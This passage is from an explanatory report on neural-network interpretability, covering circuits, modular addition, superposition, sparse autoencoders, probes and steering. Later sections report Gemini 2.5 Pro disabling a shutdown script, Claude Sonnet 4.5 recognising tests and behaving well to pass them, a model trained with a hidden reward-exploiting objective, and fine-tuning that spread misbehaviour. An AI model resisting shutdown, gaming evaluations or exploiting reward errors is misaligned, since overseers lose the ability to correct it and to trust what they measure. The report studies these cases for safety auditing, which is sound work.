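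The full Wikipedia model gave correct answers for about 660 of the 3,221 facts that had enough support in its training text. Retraining it without the supporting sentences eliminated only 261 of those correct answers. The filter may have missed some paraphrases, and a model can sometimes produce an answer from related facts. Either way, many correct answers didn't depend on the sentences that a person would have named as their source.

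Influence scores are therefore useful for finding texts that may have produced an answer, but not reliable enough to confirm that they did. Sindlinger and colleagues used models no larger than GPT-2 medium and trained each only once, though scores can vary between training runs. Earlier work they cite covered models with 7 and 35 billion parameters, and documents supporting a fact were among the top 500 in only 30–55% of cases. Checking scores by retraining takes a lot of computation, about 5,700 GPU-hours in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of grammar. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone could pick whichever attribution method supports the claim they want to make.

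### Does it explain this answer?

Martin Wattenberg, a language model researcher at Harvard, compared training to gardening in an interview with Quanta Magazine. A gardener can grow a tomato plant from seed without any idea how the plant works. Likewise, even a perfect list of the texts that made "Austin" probable wouldn't show the steps the model took.

Even a good account of a general tendency may not explain particular cases. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) studies how far models give in to pressure from users. Some gave in a lot early in pretraining, but the questions on which they did so had little relation to those on which the finished model gave in. On a scale where 1 means the same pattern as the finished model, the pretraining checkpoints scored at most 0.15. Later training on example answers and on preferences between answers produced most of the final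 pattern.

Biderman and colleagues reply that "why did the model do X on input Y?" is the less scientific question. An answer may help a company check its product, but it concerns one set of weights, while an account of the training process applies to every model the process produces. Such an account could also let people predict a behaviour before training ends, adjust the training, and eventually design it to produce the properties they want.

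Some evidence supports this view. One group trained three 6.9-billion-parameter models on differently filtered texts and kept out knowledge that served as a stand-in for dangerous biology. But theory rarely gives researchers such control. Biderman and colleagues note that nobody knows how many women to include in the training images for a profession to make an image generator show women at a chosen rate. *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that researchers identified nearly all the claimed early signs of new abilities by looking back over finished training runs.

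The reply is a reasonable argument about what scientists should study, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know why a model gave them a particular answer.

A defender could add that the full history determines the answer, since the same code, data and random numbers should produce the same weights. But OLMo-2-1B trained on about 4 trillion tokens, and each took at least as much computation as predicting one token. A full record of its training would therefore be trillions of times longer than the record of one prediction. A person can only use a summary of that history, and someone has to check that the summary is faithful, just as with a summary of the forward pass.

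The defenders' best point is that researchers can use training history to test claims about mechanisms, as they did for induction heads. In the Dallas case, they could check whether the route through Texas forms at the same time as the ability to answer for unfamiliar cities. If it forms much later, it probably didn't produce that ability. But to run this test, they first have to find the Texas features inside the network.

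## The view that networks contain readable mechanisms

Researchers began looking for features of this kind in networks that classify photographs. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, describe what they found after thousands of hours studying the neurons of one such network, InceptionV1. They had expected a mess. Instead they found many neurons whose role they could state, joined by weights that made sense once they knew what the neurons did. They made three claims about neural networks:

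1. Features are the basic units of a network. They correspond to directions in activation space, and people can study and understand them.
2. Weights connect features into circuits, which people can also study and understand.
3. Similar features and circuits form in different networks and on different tasks. This is called universality.

Olah and colleagues describe the claims as deliberately speculative. They compare these to three claims that Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839. Two of Schwann's claims survive in modern biology, but the third, that cells form much as crystals do, was badly wrong.

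Their most thorough evidence concerns curve detectors, neurons in an early layer that respond to a curved edge at a particular angle. When a program adjusted an image to make such a neuron respond as strongly as possible, the image filled with curves. When the researchers rotated a photograph that activated one detector, its response faded and the detector for the next angle began to respond. The weights fit this behavior, since each detector receives positive weights from simpler curve detectors at points along the curve and negative weights from those that respond to the opposite orientation. The researchers also set weights by hand according to this description, and the resulting neurons behaved much like the trained ones. These tests do not rule out that something else occasionally activates the neurons.

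The researchers found neurons that detect curves, which anyone might expect in an image network. They also found neurons they hadn't anticipated, which respond to fine detail on one side and smooth areas on the other. These seem to help find the edge of an object against a blurred background. So a mechanism can be readable even if nobody predicted it.

The evidence for universality was only anecdotal. Researchers had found curve detectors in several other image networks, including AlexNet and VGG19, but nobody had compared whole circuits carefully. Olah and colleagues say their programme could continue even if universality were false, though researchers might then have to study each important network from scratch.

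### Explanatory Optimism

Ayonrinde and Jaburi turn this hope into a general conjecture, the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. For neural networks, the conjecture is that people can understand the algorithms that let networks generalise to inputs they weren't trained on. The strong version covers everything important for a network's behaviour, and the weak version covers most of it.

The principle allows that people may need time, memory aids and a good teacher to learn the network's concepts. It would be false if networks relied heavily on "alien concepts", which affect the output but nobody could ever translate into human terms. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also expect the explanation to be fairly short, with a length that grows more slowly than the number of parameters and doesn't depend on the number of possible inputs.

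They give no arguments for the principle and leave some of its terms undefined. They say that if even the weak version is false, people who study mechanisms should consider working on something else. For now, support for the principle has to come from networks that researchers have managed to explain.

### A network that adds by turning a circle

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes the best-known success, a small transformer trained to add modulo 113. Adding modulo 113 means subtracting 113 from any sum of 113 or more, so 50 + 80 gives 17. The network has one layer, with four attention heads and 512 neurons, and a little over 225,000 parameters. It was trained on about 3,800 of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and learned to answer nearly all the others correctly.

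According to Nanda and colleagues, the network does this in four steps. First, the lookup table for tokens turns each number n into cos(wn) and sin(wn), the coordinates of a point on a circle. Here w = 2πk/113, and the network uses k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. With k = 14, adding one to a number moves its point by about 44.6 degrees. Ignoring whole turns, 50 lies at about 70 degrees and 80 at about 328 degrees.

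Next, the attention heads and neurons combine the two points. The identities are

cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb).

In the example, the angles add up to 398 degrees, which is the same direction as 38 degrees. The number 17 also lies at 38 degrees. The network never has to subtract 113, because a full turn brings a point back to where it started.

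The network then scores every candidate answer c using a third identity:

cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b)) sin(wc).

For a given c, cos(wc) and sin(wc) are constants, so fixed weights can do this step. The score reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer.

Finally, the network adds the scores from the five frequencies. One frequency alone would barely separate the right answer from some wrong ones. With k = 14, eight steps make almost a full turn, so the right answer, 17, scores 1 and the wrong answer 25 scores 0.998. If all five frequencies count equally, 17 gets a total of 5 and 25 gets about 1.4.

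### How Nanda and colleagues checked the account

They first looked for the circles in the weights. A Fourier transform, which splits a pattern into waves of different frequencies, showed that the lookup table contained only six non-negligible frequencies. The later parts of the network used five of them. The matrix that converts neuron activations into scores consisted almost entirely of sines and cosines at those five frequencies, and the remainder was below 0.55% of the matrix's size.

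They then checked whether the neurons produced the terms that the third identity requires, cos(w(a+b)) and sin(w(a+b)). For each frequency, they examined the two combinations of neurons that feed into the scores. The two functions accounted for 93% to 98% of the variation in these combinations.

The most demanding tests changed the network. Of the 512 neurons, 433 closely followed a formula built from sines and cosines of a single frequency. Replacing all 433 with their formulas raised the loss by only 3% and didn't affect accuracy. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores raised the loss substantially. Removing everything else from the scores reduced the loss by 70%, so what the explanation left out was mostly noise.

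The network's training also bears on Wolfram's argument. The network first memorised its training examples, and its accuracy on new pairs stayed low until roughly 10,000 passes through the data, then rose sharply. Researchers call this delayed generalisation grokking. Nanda and colleagues found that the circular algorithm had been forming gradually since about pass 1,400, alongside the memorised answers. The sharp rise came when training removed those answers.

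They attribute the removal to weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step unless fitting the data counteracts it. Without weight decay or some similar pressure, the networks didn't grok. Wolfram's search for rule arrays had no such pressure against useless structure, which may be one reason this network is readable and his arrays aren't.

### What later work changed

Nanda and colleagues described the neurons' inputs and outputs, but not how the neurons turn one into the other. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) explains this step for a similar network that adds modulo 59 and whose fixed attention averages the two points. With the angles from the example above, the midpoint lies in the direction of 19 degrees, and the neurons double this angle to get the 38 degrees needed.

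They manage this because each neuron reads the midpoint with its own shift φ and contributes to the scores with twice that shift. Adding up many neurons with evenly spread shifts approximates an integral:

∫ ReLU[cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ)] cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a+b−c)),

where φ runs from −π to π and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Each neuron acts like one of the thin rectangles that students use to estimate the area under a curve. Yip and colleagues used this account to calculate a limit on the neuron layer's error from its weights, without running the network on every pair. This is good evidence of understanding, since a mere list of inputs and outputs would not allow it. They found the same pattern in another 150 transformers.

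Researchers had called the averaging method the "Pizza". They believed that networks with ordinary, trainable attention used a different method, the "Clock", in which the attention heads already produce the summed angle. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) re-examined published networks of both types. In both, the inputs to the neurons formed nearly the same flat disc, as expected from averaging. They conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but does not arise in practice.

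So even the field's most carefully tested explanation needed a correction to its middle step. The correction left the circles, the few frequencies and the peak at the right answer unchanged. The tests by Nanda and colleagues had mostly checked those parts, and could not show which computations happened in attention and which in the neurons.

The apparent split between Clock and Pizza had also seemed to count against universality. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that all the known solutions follow one template. Each neuron is active for a set of answers that lie close together on its circle, and the right answer is the one shared by the sets for different frequencies. The number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. By their theorem, with modulus 113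 and six random frequencies, there is at least a 90% chance that the right answer outscores every other by more than a tenth of its own score.

*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found similar methods in a different kind of network, an image generator that had learned to add using periodic features and trigonometric identities. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) extended the original account to other mathematical operations, including combining permutations, but McCracken and colleagues report that later work on permutations refuted this extension.

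Multiplication modulo a prime looked like a harder case. Networks learned it, but a Fourier transform showed all frequencies and no clear pattern. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) argues that researchers had used the wrong transform. Modulo 7, for example, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3. Since 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, their product is 3⁵, which is 5. Multiplying the numbers amounts to adding their exponents. When researchers order the numbers by exponent, only a few frequencies remain, and they can see that the network uses the same method that networks use for addition.

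The multiplication network shows that people can fail to find a mechanism because of how they describe a network, though it doesn't show that Wolfram's arrays also have a readable description.

### Features that share neurons

The addition network is easier to read than most because the majority of its neurons use a single frequency. InceptionV1, by contrast, has a neuron that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cats' legs. Olah and colleagues point out that if one neuron with five meanings connects to another with five, the single weight between them could stand for any of 25 connections. They also found a neuron that detected cars and little else, but in the next layer the network spread its car feature over neurons that mainly detected dogs. Spreading a feature over neurons that also detect other things is called superposition, and it is the main obstacle to reading larger networks.

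Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, produced it deliberately. Their network squeezes a list of feature values x into a shorter list h and then tries to recover the original:

h = Wx,  x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

Training minimised the squared difference between x and x′, weighted by feature importance. When every feature was always active, the network stored only as many features as h had numbers and dropped the rest. It stored more features than that when most were zero on any given input.

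An example with five features and two numbers shows why this works. Each feature has an arrow of length 1 in the plane, and the arrows point 72 degrees apart. To read a feature, the network multiplies h by that feature's arrow. If only feature 1 is active, at 1, its reading is 1, its two neighbours' readings are cos 72°, or about 0.31, and the other two are −0.81. If every entry of b is −0.31, the neighbours' readings drop to zero, ReLU turns the negative readings into zero, and only feature 1 remains, at 0.69. Slightly longer arrows would bring it back to 1.

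The network gives the wrong output when features 1 and 3 are active together. Their arrows add up to a shorter arrow that points exactly along feature 2. After the subtraction, the values for features 1 and 3 are zero and the value for feature 2 is 0.31, so the output shows only feature 2, the one feature of the three that is absent.

How much this matters depends on how often features occur together. If each of five features is active 5% of the time, independently of the others, two or more are active on about 2% of inputs. If each is active half the time, this happens on 81% of inputs. The network therefore gains from superposition when features are rare. Superposition seems well suited to language, because most topics, names and grammatical constructions are absent from any given sentence. Elhage and colleagues caution that it is very unclear how far their results carry over to real networks.

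### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

If a network has packed its features together in this way, researchers can try to unpack them. They usually do so with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained on activations recorded from the first. Let x now be one recorded activation vector, with perhaps a few thousand numbers. The encoder turns it into a much longer list of feature strengths:

f = ReLU(W_e(x − b_d) + b_e).

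The decoder tries to rebuild the activation from them:

x̂ = W_d f + b_d.

Each column of W_d is the direction of one feature, and the columns together form the dictionary. In the standard version, training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ f_i,

while keeping each column at length 1. The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activation. The second penalises the total strength of the features in use, which pushes most of them to zero. A larger λ gives shorter descriptions but less accurate ones.

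The five arrows show what the penalty does. An activation along arrow 1 could come from feature 1 at strength 1, or from its two neighbours at strength 1.62 each. Both combinations rebuild it perfectly, but the first has a total strength of 1 and the second 3.24, so the penalty steers training toward the single feature. When features 1 and 3 are both active at strength 1, however, the combination with the lowest total is feature 2 alone at strength 0.62, so the method identifies the wrong feature. The method depends on such coincidences being rare. They should be much rarer with thousands of dimensions than with two, but nobody can check this directly without already knowing the features.

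After training, researchers look at the texts on which each entry of f is large and try to say what those texts have in common. The autoencoder supplies only directions, so people or other models have to label them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi add that the directions also depend on theoretical assumptions. Anyone who uses the method assumes that features add linearly and that few are active at once. Some variants keep only the strongest features, which assumes that weak features are rarely important.

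A sparse autoencoder describes the activations at one point in the network. It doesn't explain how a layer of neurons turns one set of features into another, which is the same gap that Yip and colleagues found in the account of modular addition. A transcoder addresses this. Its encoder and decoder have much the same form, but x is the input to a neuron layer and the target is that layer's output:

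‖MLP(x) − (W_d f + b_d)‖² + λ Σ f_i,

where MLP(x) stands for what the neurons compute. Researchers can then put the transcoder in place of the neurons. One feature's direct effect on a feature in a later layer is its strength times a fixed number, found by multiplying the decoder direction of the first by the encoder weights of the second. (This ignores attention and any rescaling between layers.) Such links are the raw material for attempts to trace a whole prediction.

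A transcoder is trained only to match a layer's output, so it may compute that output by different steps than the layer does and fail to be faithful. Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest that the account of how networks do modular addition is faithful, but that some other accounts fit less well, and that substituting them for part of the network noticeably changes its performance.

### From arithmetic to language

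None of this shows that readable mechanisms are typical. For that, optimists can appeal to the success of networks in general. Ayonrinde and Jaburi adapt an argument from the philosophy of science, which says that it would be a miracle if scientific theories predicted so well while being far from the truth. An optimist could develop it as follows:

1. Language models do well on texts they have never seen, which luck and memorised examples can't explain.
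2. They must therefore have learned regularities in the data.
3. A regularity is something that allows a shorter description of the data.
4. So a short description of what a model has learned exists.
5. People could understand that description.

The addition network fits each step. A full table of sums has 12,769 entries, whereas the algorithm needs only a few identities and five frequencies. During training, the network moved from stored answers to the algorithm. According to *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023), this happens because the general solution can produce equally confident answers with smaller weights, so training that penalises large weights favours it.

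The argument has gaps when applied to language. Many small regularities can add up to a long description, as Lillicrap and Kording argue about knowledge of objects. Good performance also doesn't prove that the rules are general. Predictions about text can be better or worse, rather than simply right or wrong like a sum, so a large collection of unreliable rules of thumb may predict quite well. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that models sometimes work this way. The final step, to Explanatory Optimism itself, also has a gap, because a short description isn't necessarily intelligible.

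The researchers who studied addition also had advantages that researchers studying language lack. They knew exactly what function the network computed, could test it on every possible input, and had the right mathematics available. *Represented Is Not Computed* (2026) observes that relations in natural language are rarely precise enough to define a candidate algorithm, and studies a network that extracts digits of numbers instead. The Dallas prompt is an exception, but it is much harder to write down a hypothesis for why a model continues a letter of condolence with "although" rather than "but".

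Nanda and colleagues note that their analysis took a lot of manual work, and that larger models use more circuits for harder tasks. Sparse autoencoders and transcoders automate part of the search, but researchers who use them lose the advantage of knowing in advance what to look for.

The multiplication result gives optimists a reason to keep looking when a network seems unreadable. But mathematicians understood exponents modulo a prime long before anyone trained a network on them, and there is no comparable theory of what a model must compute to continue a text. Without one, no failed search could prove an optimist wrong, because they can always say that the right description is still missing.

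## The view that partial understanding is enough

Neel Nanda, who led the work on the addition network, now runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind. By the end of 2025, his team had given up on fully reverse-engineering networks. In the introduction to an interview that year, Robert Wiblin reports that Nanda thinks the field's most ambitious vision is probably dead.

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argues that people can already do useful things with a network they understand only in part, and that most researchers should concentrate on those. The team says it can't rule out that more time and investment would produce complete explanations.

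### Judging a method by a task

In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) argues that researchers should tie their work to tasks they can test on today's models. A researcher first picks a goal that matters for the safety of future systems, such as stopping models from acting differently when someone tests them. The researcher then finds a "proxy task", a smaller version of the goal at which they can clearly succeed or fail on a current model. They try the simplest methods first and move on to complicated ones only if those fail.

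The team followed this procedure when Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, seemed to resist being shut down. Gemini was solving maths problems, and its instructions warned that requesting the next problem would trigger a shutdown. Sometimes it disabled the shutdown script. The researchers read the text Gemini had written before acting and concluded that it was confused, because it couldn't both finish the problems and allow the shutdown. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that Gemini always complied once the prompt made clear that shutdown took priority. The researchers changed the behaviour by clearing up the conflict, without looking inside the network or learning how Gemini weighed the two instructions.

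Google DeepMind gives several reasons for doubting that complete explanations are close. Sparse autoencoders still reconstruct activations with considerable error, and the error shows no sign of disappearing. When a researcher switches off one part of a network, other parts can compensate, so the effect on the output may understate the disabled part's normal role. Current models also write long texts, call tools and react to the results, so a single decision can depend on thousands of forward passes.

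The pragmatic view keeps one of the tests from the start of this report, the ability to predict new behaviour, and drops completeness. The risk is that a method can succeed at a task without revealing anything about the network. The DeepMind researchers accept this for some tasks but recommend others that require understanding, such as predicting which small change to a prompt will stop a model from deceiving. They also warn that a proxy can mislead. A lie detector that only detects when a model writes "I should lie now" could score perfectly on a badly designed test but miss every model that lies without writing such a statement.

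A commenter on the post objects that important discoveries rarely start from a plan to be useful, and that Newton and Darwin couldn't have said in advance what their theories would be good for. The team replies that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but that too many already do. This is reasonable advice for researchers entering the field now, but it would have counted against Nanda's work on the addition network a few years earlier, because that network was a toy model and the team now wants a special justification for studying toy models.

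### A simple probe beats the autoencoder

The DeepMind team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and mostly measured progress by how accurately an autoencoder rebuilt the activations with a given number of active features. They later regretted relying on this measure, because nobody knew how much error was acceptable or what reducing it would let people do.

In work announced in March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues instead tried the practical task of detecting when a user is asking for something harmful. They used activations from layer 20 of a Gemma 2 chat model with 9 billion parameters. Many of the harmful requests were wrapped in a jailbreak, which is text designed to get a model to comply. The researchers also wrapped requests in harmless instructions, such as asking how many words the request contained. They trained on 4,046 examples. For the hardest test, they kept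 3,850 examples from other datasets, with unfamiliar jailbreaks and instructions.

The baseline was a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the activation's numbers. Smith and colleagues scored it by the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a random harmful prompt gets a higher score than a random harmless one. Random guessing scores 0.5. The linear probe scored 1.0 on the training data and over 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts.

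The researchers had expected a probe built from a few autoencoder features to do better on the unfamiliar prompts, since a probe that relies on a handful of real concepts should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns. A probe using the best single feature couldn't fit the training data. One using about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse than the linear probe on unfamiliar prompts. Training the autoencoder further on chat conversations closed only about half of the gap.

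The autoencoder caused part of the problem by discarding information that mattered mostly on unfamiliar prompts. When the researchers trained a linear probe on the reconstructed activations instead of the originals, its AUROC fell by about 0.001 on the training data and by 0.048 on the unfamiliar prompts.

The features may have done badly because the autoencoder missed the model's concept of harmful intent. It is also possible that the model has no such concept, in which case the linear probe was combining many weak clues. Smith and colleagues say they find it hard to draw a clear conclusion, but they still gave autoencoder research a lower priority, partly because other groups were reporting similar results.

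Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, ran a much broader comparison on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page or whether an athlete plays basketball. They tested whether adding autoencoder probes to a set of five standard methods would improve results. For each task, they picked the method that did best on validation data, then measured its AUROC on separate test data.

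With plenty of balanced data, this procedure picked an autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance dropped slightly. This can happen when a method does best on validation data by luck and then does worse on the test. The researchers then made the tasks harder by using as few as two training examples or by making one answer much rarer than the other. Autoencoder probes gave no meaningful average improvement in either case. In direct comparisons, they did worse than ordinary logistic regression when many of the training labels were wrong, and often when the test examples were in another language or named cartoon characters instead of historical figures.

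Autoencoders did help researchers inspect their data. Smith and colleagues noticed that one of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks. Only the harmless set contained questions, so a probe could have scored well by detecting punctuation. They fixed the data, which probably helped the linear probe too, so the comparison may understate the autoencoder's value. However, Kantamneni and colleagues found similar flaws by looking at the texts that an ordinary probe responded to most strongly. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes a pattern in which autoencoders first looked promising but lost their advantage once the researchers had worked hard on a baseline.

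The winning probe doesn't explain the model's answer either. It is a list of weights, which don't show what the model detected in a prompt or how that affected the answer. On the pragmatic view, this is acceptable because the task was to catch harmful requests.

### Steering with a prompt, a vector or a feature

Researchers can also use internal directions to change what a model does, which they call steering. A simple way to find a direction is to record activations on texts that express a concept and on texts that don't, and then subtract the averages:

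w = mean(h with the concept) − mean(h without it).

Adding a multiple of w to the activations while the model writes should push it towards the concept. With an autoencoder, one instead fixes a chosen feature at some strength α. Suppose z is the feature's original strength and d its direction. If the researcher also restores whatever the autoencoder failed to rebuild, everything else cancels and the new activation is

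h′ = h + (α − z) d.

So both methods move the activation along a line, and they differ mainly in how they find its direction. Unlike the autoencoder, the first method needs labelled examples.

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared these methods with each other and with ordinary ways of controlling a model. They took 500 concepts for each of four layers, two in a Gemma 2 model with 2 billion parameters and two in the one with 9 billion. Methods that needed labelled data got 144 examples per concept. Another language model then rated the steered answers from 0 to 2 on whether they included the concept (c), followed the user's instruction (i) and read fluently (f). The overall score was the harmonic mean:

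3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f).

An answer with scores of 2, 2 and 1 gets 1.5 overall. If any of the three scores is 0, the overall score is 0, so an answer that talks about the Golden Gate Bridge but ignores the question gets 0.

Asking for the concept in the prompt worked best, followed by fine-tuning, which adjusts the model's weights using examples. Autoencoders did worse than the difference in averages at steering and at detecting whether a text contained a concept. A new method from Wu and colleagues, which learns one direction per concept from labelled examples, was competitive on both tasks.

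AxBench took its concepts from lists of autoencoder features that language models had labelled. If a label is wrong, steering with that feature will fail even when the feature works well. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, tested whether better labels would help. They used posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, where users had tagged the topics, and matched features to tags by checking which features were active on which posts. They discarded features that seemed unlikely to affect the output and kept the best 50 matches. They also chose the steering strength separately for each feature, whereas Wu and colleagues had used one setting for all.

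With these changes, autoencoders steered models almost as well as LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning, but still worse than prompting. The original result therefore seems to have understated what the features can do, though the new method selects the features most likely to succeed. It also needs labelled data to choose them, which removes much of the appeal of autoencoders.

Jørgensen and Hansen point out that prompting has an unfair advantage, because developers train chat models to follow instructions. The unfairness matters little to someone who wants a poem about baseball, but it matters more when the instruction itself might change the behaviour under study, as in tests of whether a model is safe.

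### What internal evidence has found

Before Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, it measured a 0% rate of misaligned behaviour in its standard tests. According to Google DeepMind, this was because the model had become much better at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action to pass. Telling the model that a situation was real probably wouldn't have helped, since a tester could write that too. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic instead took a direction associated with being evaluated and subtracted it from the model's activations, and the measured rate rose to about 8%.

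The team got this direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better. The DeepMind researchers regard the case as strong evidence for their approach, because the method was simple and the team had only a very incomplete picture of the model's internals. But steering can also damage a model, and a damaged model might misbehave for reasons unrelated to tests. One way to check is to subtract random vectors of the same size and see whether the rate rises as much. The 8% is good evidence that the original 0% was too reassuring, but it is not an estimate of how the model behaves in normal use, where nobody subtracts anything.

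Nobody knows in advance what problems a released model has. In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic therefore created a known problem by training a model to pursue a hidden objective. The model was to do whatever it believed the scoring programs used in training would reward, including things they rewarded by mistake. Four teams who didn't know the objective then looked for it. Three found it, using methods that included sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and attempts to trick the model into revealing it. The fourth team, which could query the model but had neither its weights nor its training data, did not find it.

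Google DeepMind counts this exercise among the successes of autoencoders, because they can suggest possibilities that a researcher wouldn't have thought of. But searching the training data for passages with a relevant meaning also worked well, so the result doesn't show that the features were necessary. Access to the data may have mattered as much as access to the activations. The exercise also tested only one planted objective, so three successes out of four is a poor estimate of how often such an audit would succeed.

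In 2025, researchers at OpenAI used autoencoders to study why a model fine-tuned on bad answers in one narrow area, such as insecure code or wrong medical advice, can begin to misbehave on unrelated questions. They compared the model's features before and after fine-tuning and found several that had become more active and seemed to represent kinds of character, or "personas". The most important one responded strongly to quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made the original model misbehave, and suppressing it in the fine-tuned model reduced the misbehaviour.

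This is closer to an explanation than the probe for harmful requests. It suggests that the model learned to write like a certain sort of character rather than learning many separate bad habits, which would explain why the damage spread. It also predicts the effect of changing the feature, and the results of the interventions matched. It doesn't explain how the feature produces any particular bad answer. Ordinary fine-tuning on a few hundred more examples, all good ones, was enough to largely restore the model's behaviour.

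### Studying representations instead of mechanisms

Hendrycks and Hiscott also want to drop complete explanations, but they go further than Nanda's team. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), they argue that the search for mechanisms starts at the wrong level. They compare a language model to the weather or a mind, systems in which a huge number of parts affect each other weakly. Meteorologists don't follow individual molecules, and psychologists don't explain a decision neuron by neuron. A driver often can't say why they chose one parking space over the next, and Hendrycks and Hiscott see no reason to expect a tidier account of a model's choices.

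They also note that the weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind has to fit in about a paragraph. If a paragraph could capture the model's behaviour, they argue, it should be possible to build a far smaller model that does the same job.

Like Cheng's argument, this is a reason to doubt that everything a model does can be summarized briefly, but not that one prediction or one method can be. The weather comparison can also be used against this argument. Forecasters ignore molecules, but their computers solve equations for how air moves, heats up and cools, and those equations describe a mechanism at a coarser scale.

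Hendrycks and Hiscott also point to the field's record. In a 2021 study of the language model BERT, a neuron seemed to respond to one kind of sentence, but the pattern vanished on a different set of texts. In 2023, DeepMind researchers spent months finding the parts of the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla that handled a specific task, and those parts did worse when the format of the task changed slightly. The article concludes that the returns have been "roughly nonexistent". That is too harsh if one counts partial successes, as Google DeepMind does, but the article and DeepMind agree that the field has invested too much in some methods.

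Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend representation engineering, in which researchers look for patterns of activity across many neurons that correspond to something like honesty, and then strengthen or weaken them. They note that models often keep much of their behaviour when researchers remove entire layers, which suggests that the individual parts matter less than their organisation. They report using representation engineering to make models more honest and harder to attack, and to remove dangerous knowledge.

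In practice this often leads to the same tools that Nanda's team prefers. The direction that Anthropic subtracted from Sonnet 4.5 is a pattern of this kind, and finding it required no circuit. But the pragmatists are not committed to one level of description and would use a circuit if it worked better. Representation engineering also has to be compared with baselines. In AxBench, methods that work on representations were the best at detecting concepts, but most of them were worse at steering than prompting or fine-tuning.

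### Failing to find something dangerous

Partial understanding is most useful when it reveals something in a model, but safety often requires assurance that something is absent, such as a hidden goal or a tendency to deceive. Finding several harmless mechanisms can't provide that assurance, because a dangerous one may be in the part nobody has explained. Even an account of 99% of a model's behaviour would leave out the rarest cases, which are often the ones that cause harm. Hendrycks and Hiscott use this point against mechanistic explanations, but it applies just as much to identifying a direction in a model's activations that represents honesty, which leaves far more of the model's behaviour unexplained.

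A calculation with invented numbers shows how much a clean result can tell us. Suppose that one model in ten has a dangerous mechanism, and that a check finds it half the time when it is present and never raises a false alarm. After a clean result, the probability that the model is dangerous falls from 10% to

0.1 × 0.5 / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9) ≈ 5.3%.

If the check finds only one dangerous mechanism in twenty, the probability falls only to 9.5%. A clean result is therefore informative only if the check has a good chance of finding the problem, and there is no good way to estimate that chance for a kind of mechanism nobody has ever seen. Testing the check on planted objectives helps, but it measures success only on problems that people knew how to plant.

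Pragmatists mostly accept this and reply that no other method offers certainty either. Tests of behaviour have the same weakness, as the 0% for Sonnet 4.5 shows. Pragmatists propose instead using several imperfect checks that fail in different ways. If four independent checks of the first kind all find nothing wrong, the probability of danger in the example drops to about 0.7%.

This result depends mostly on the checks being independent. If all four miss the same models, the last three add nothing and the probability stays at 5.3%. A model that recognises tests might pass every behavioural check, which is a good reason to include a check on activations. But the internal checks could also miss the same models, for instance if they all assume that a network represents deception as a direction. A capable model might also come to represent things in ways that these tools miss, particularly if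 developers train it until the tools no longer flag anything.

The reply is stronger for monitoring a model in use than for certifying it before release. By the estimate given earlier, a model with 9 billion parameters performs about 18 billion operations per token. A linear probe adds only a few thousand, so it can check every request. Suppose that 1,000 of a million requests are harmful, and that a probe catches 99% of them but also flags 1% of the harmless ones. It will flag 990 harmful requests and 9,990 harmless ones. These flags would be useless as final verdicts, but a slower and more accurate system would then have to read only about 11,000 requests instead of a million. This screening can reduce harm even if nobody knows how the model processes a request.

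### Amodei's goal for 2027

In an April 2025 essay, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, set a more ambitious target. He wanted interpretability to reliably detect most problems with a model by 2027. The target is compatible with the pragmatic view because it doesn't require a complete explanation of the network, though researchers would need to know roughly what share of the problems they miss.

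As of October 2026, the evidence described here falls well short of that goal. The audit of Sonnet 4.5 dealt only partially with a problem that researchers already suspected. The search for a planted objective involved only one objective, and OpenAI's researchers knew that their model misbehaved before they looked for the cause. Jørgensen and Hansen's results from May 2026 strengthen the case for steering with autoencoder features, but the researchers chose the topics in advance. Eight months after Amodei's essay, Google DeepMind judged that most existing techniques work poorly on the behaviours that now matter most, which involve large models acting over many steps in complicated settings. Reaching the goal would take a high rate of success across a series of audits with many different hidden problems, including some that the tools' designers hadn't anticipated.

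Amodei also mentions decisions that must legally be explainable. Partial understanding helps less with these. Even if a bank used probes to show that its model rarely relies on an applicant's race, an applicant could still fairly ask why the model turned them down.

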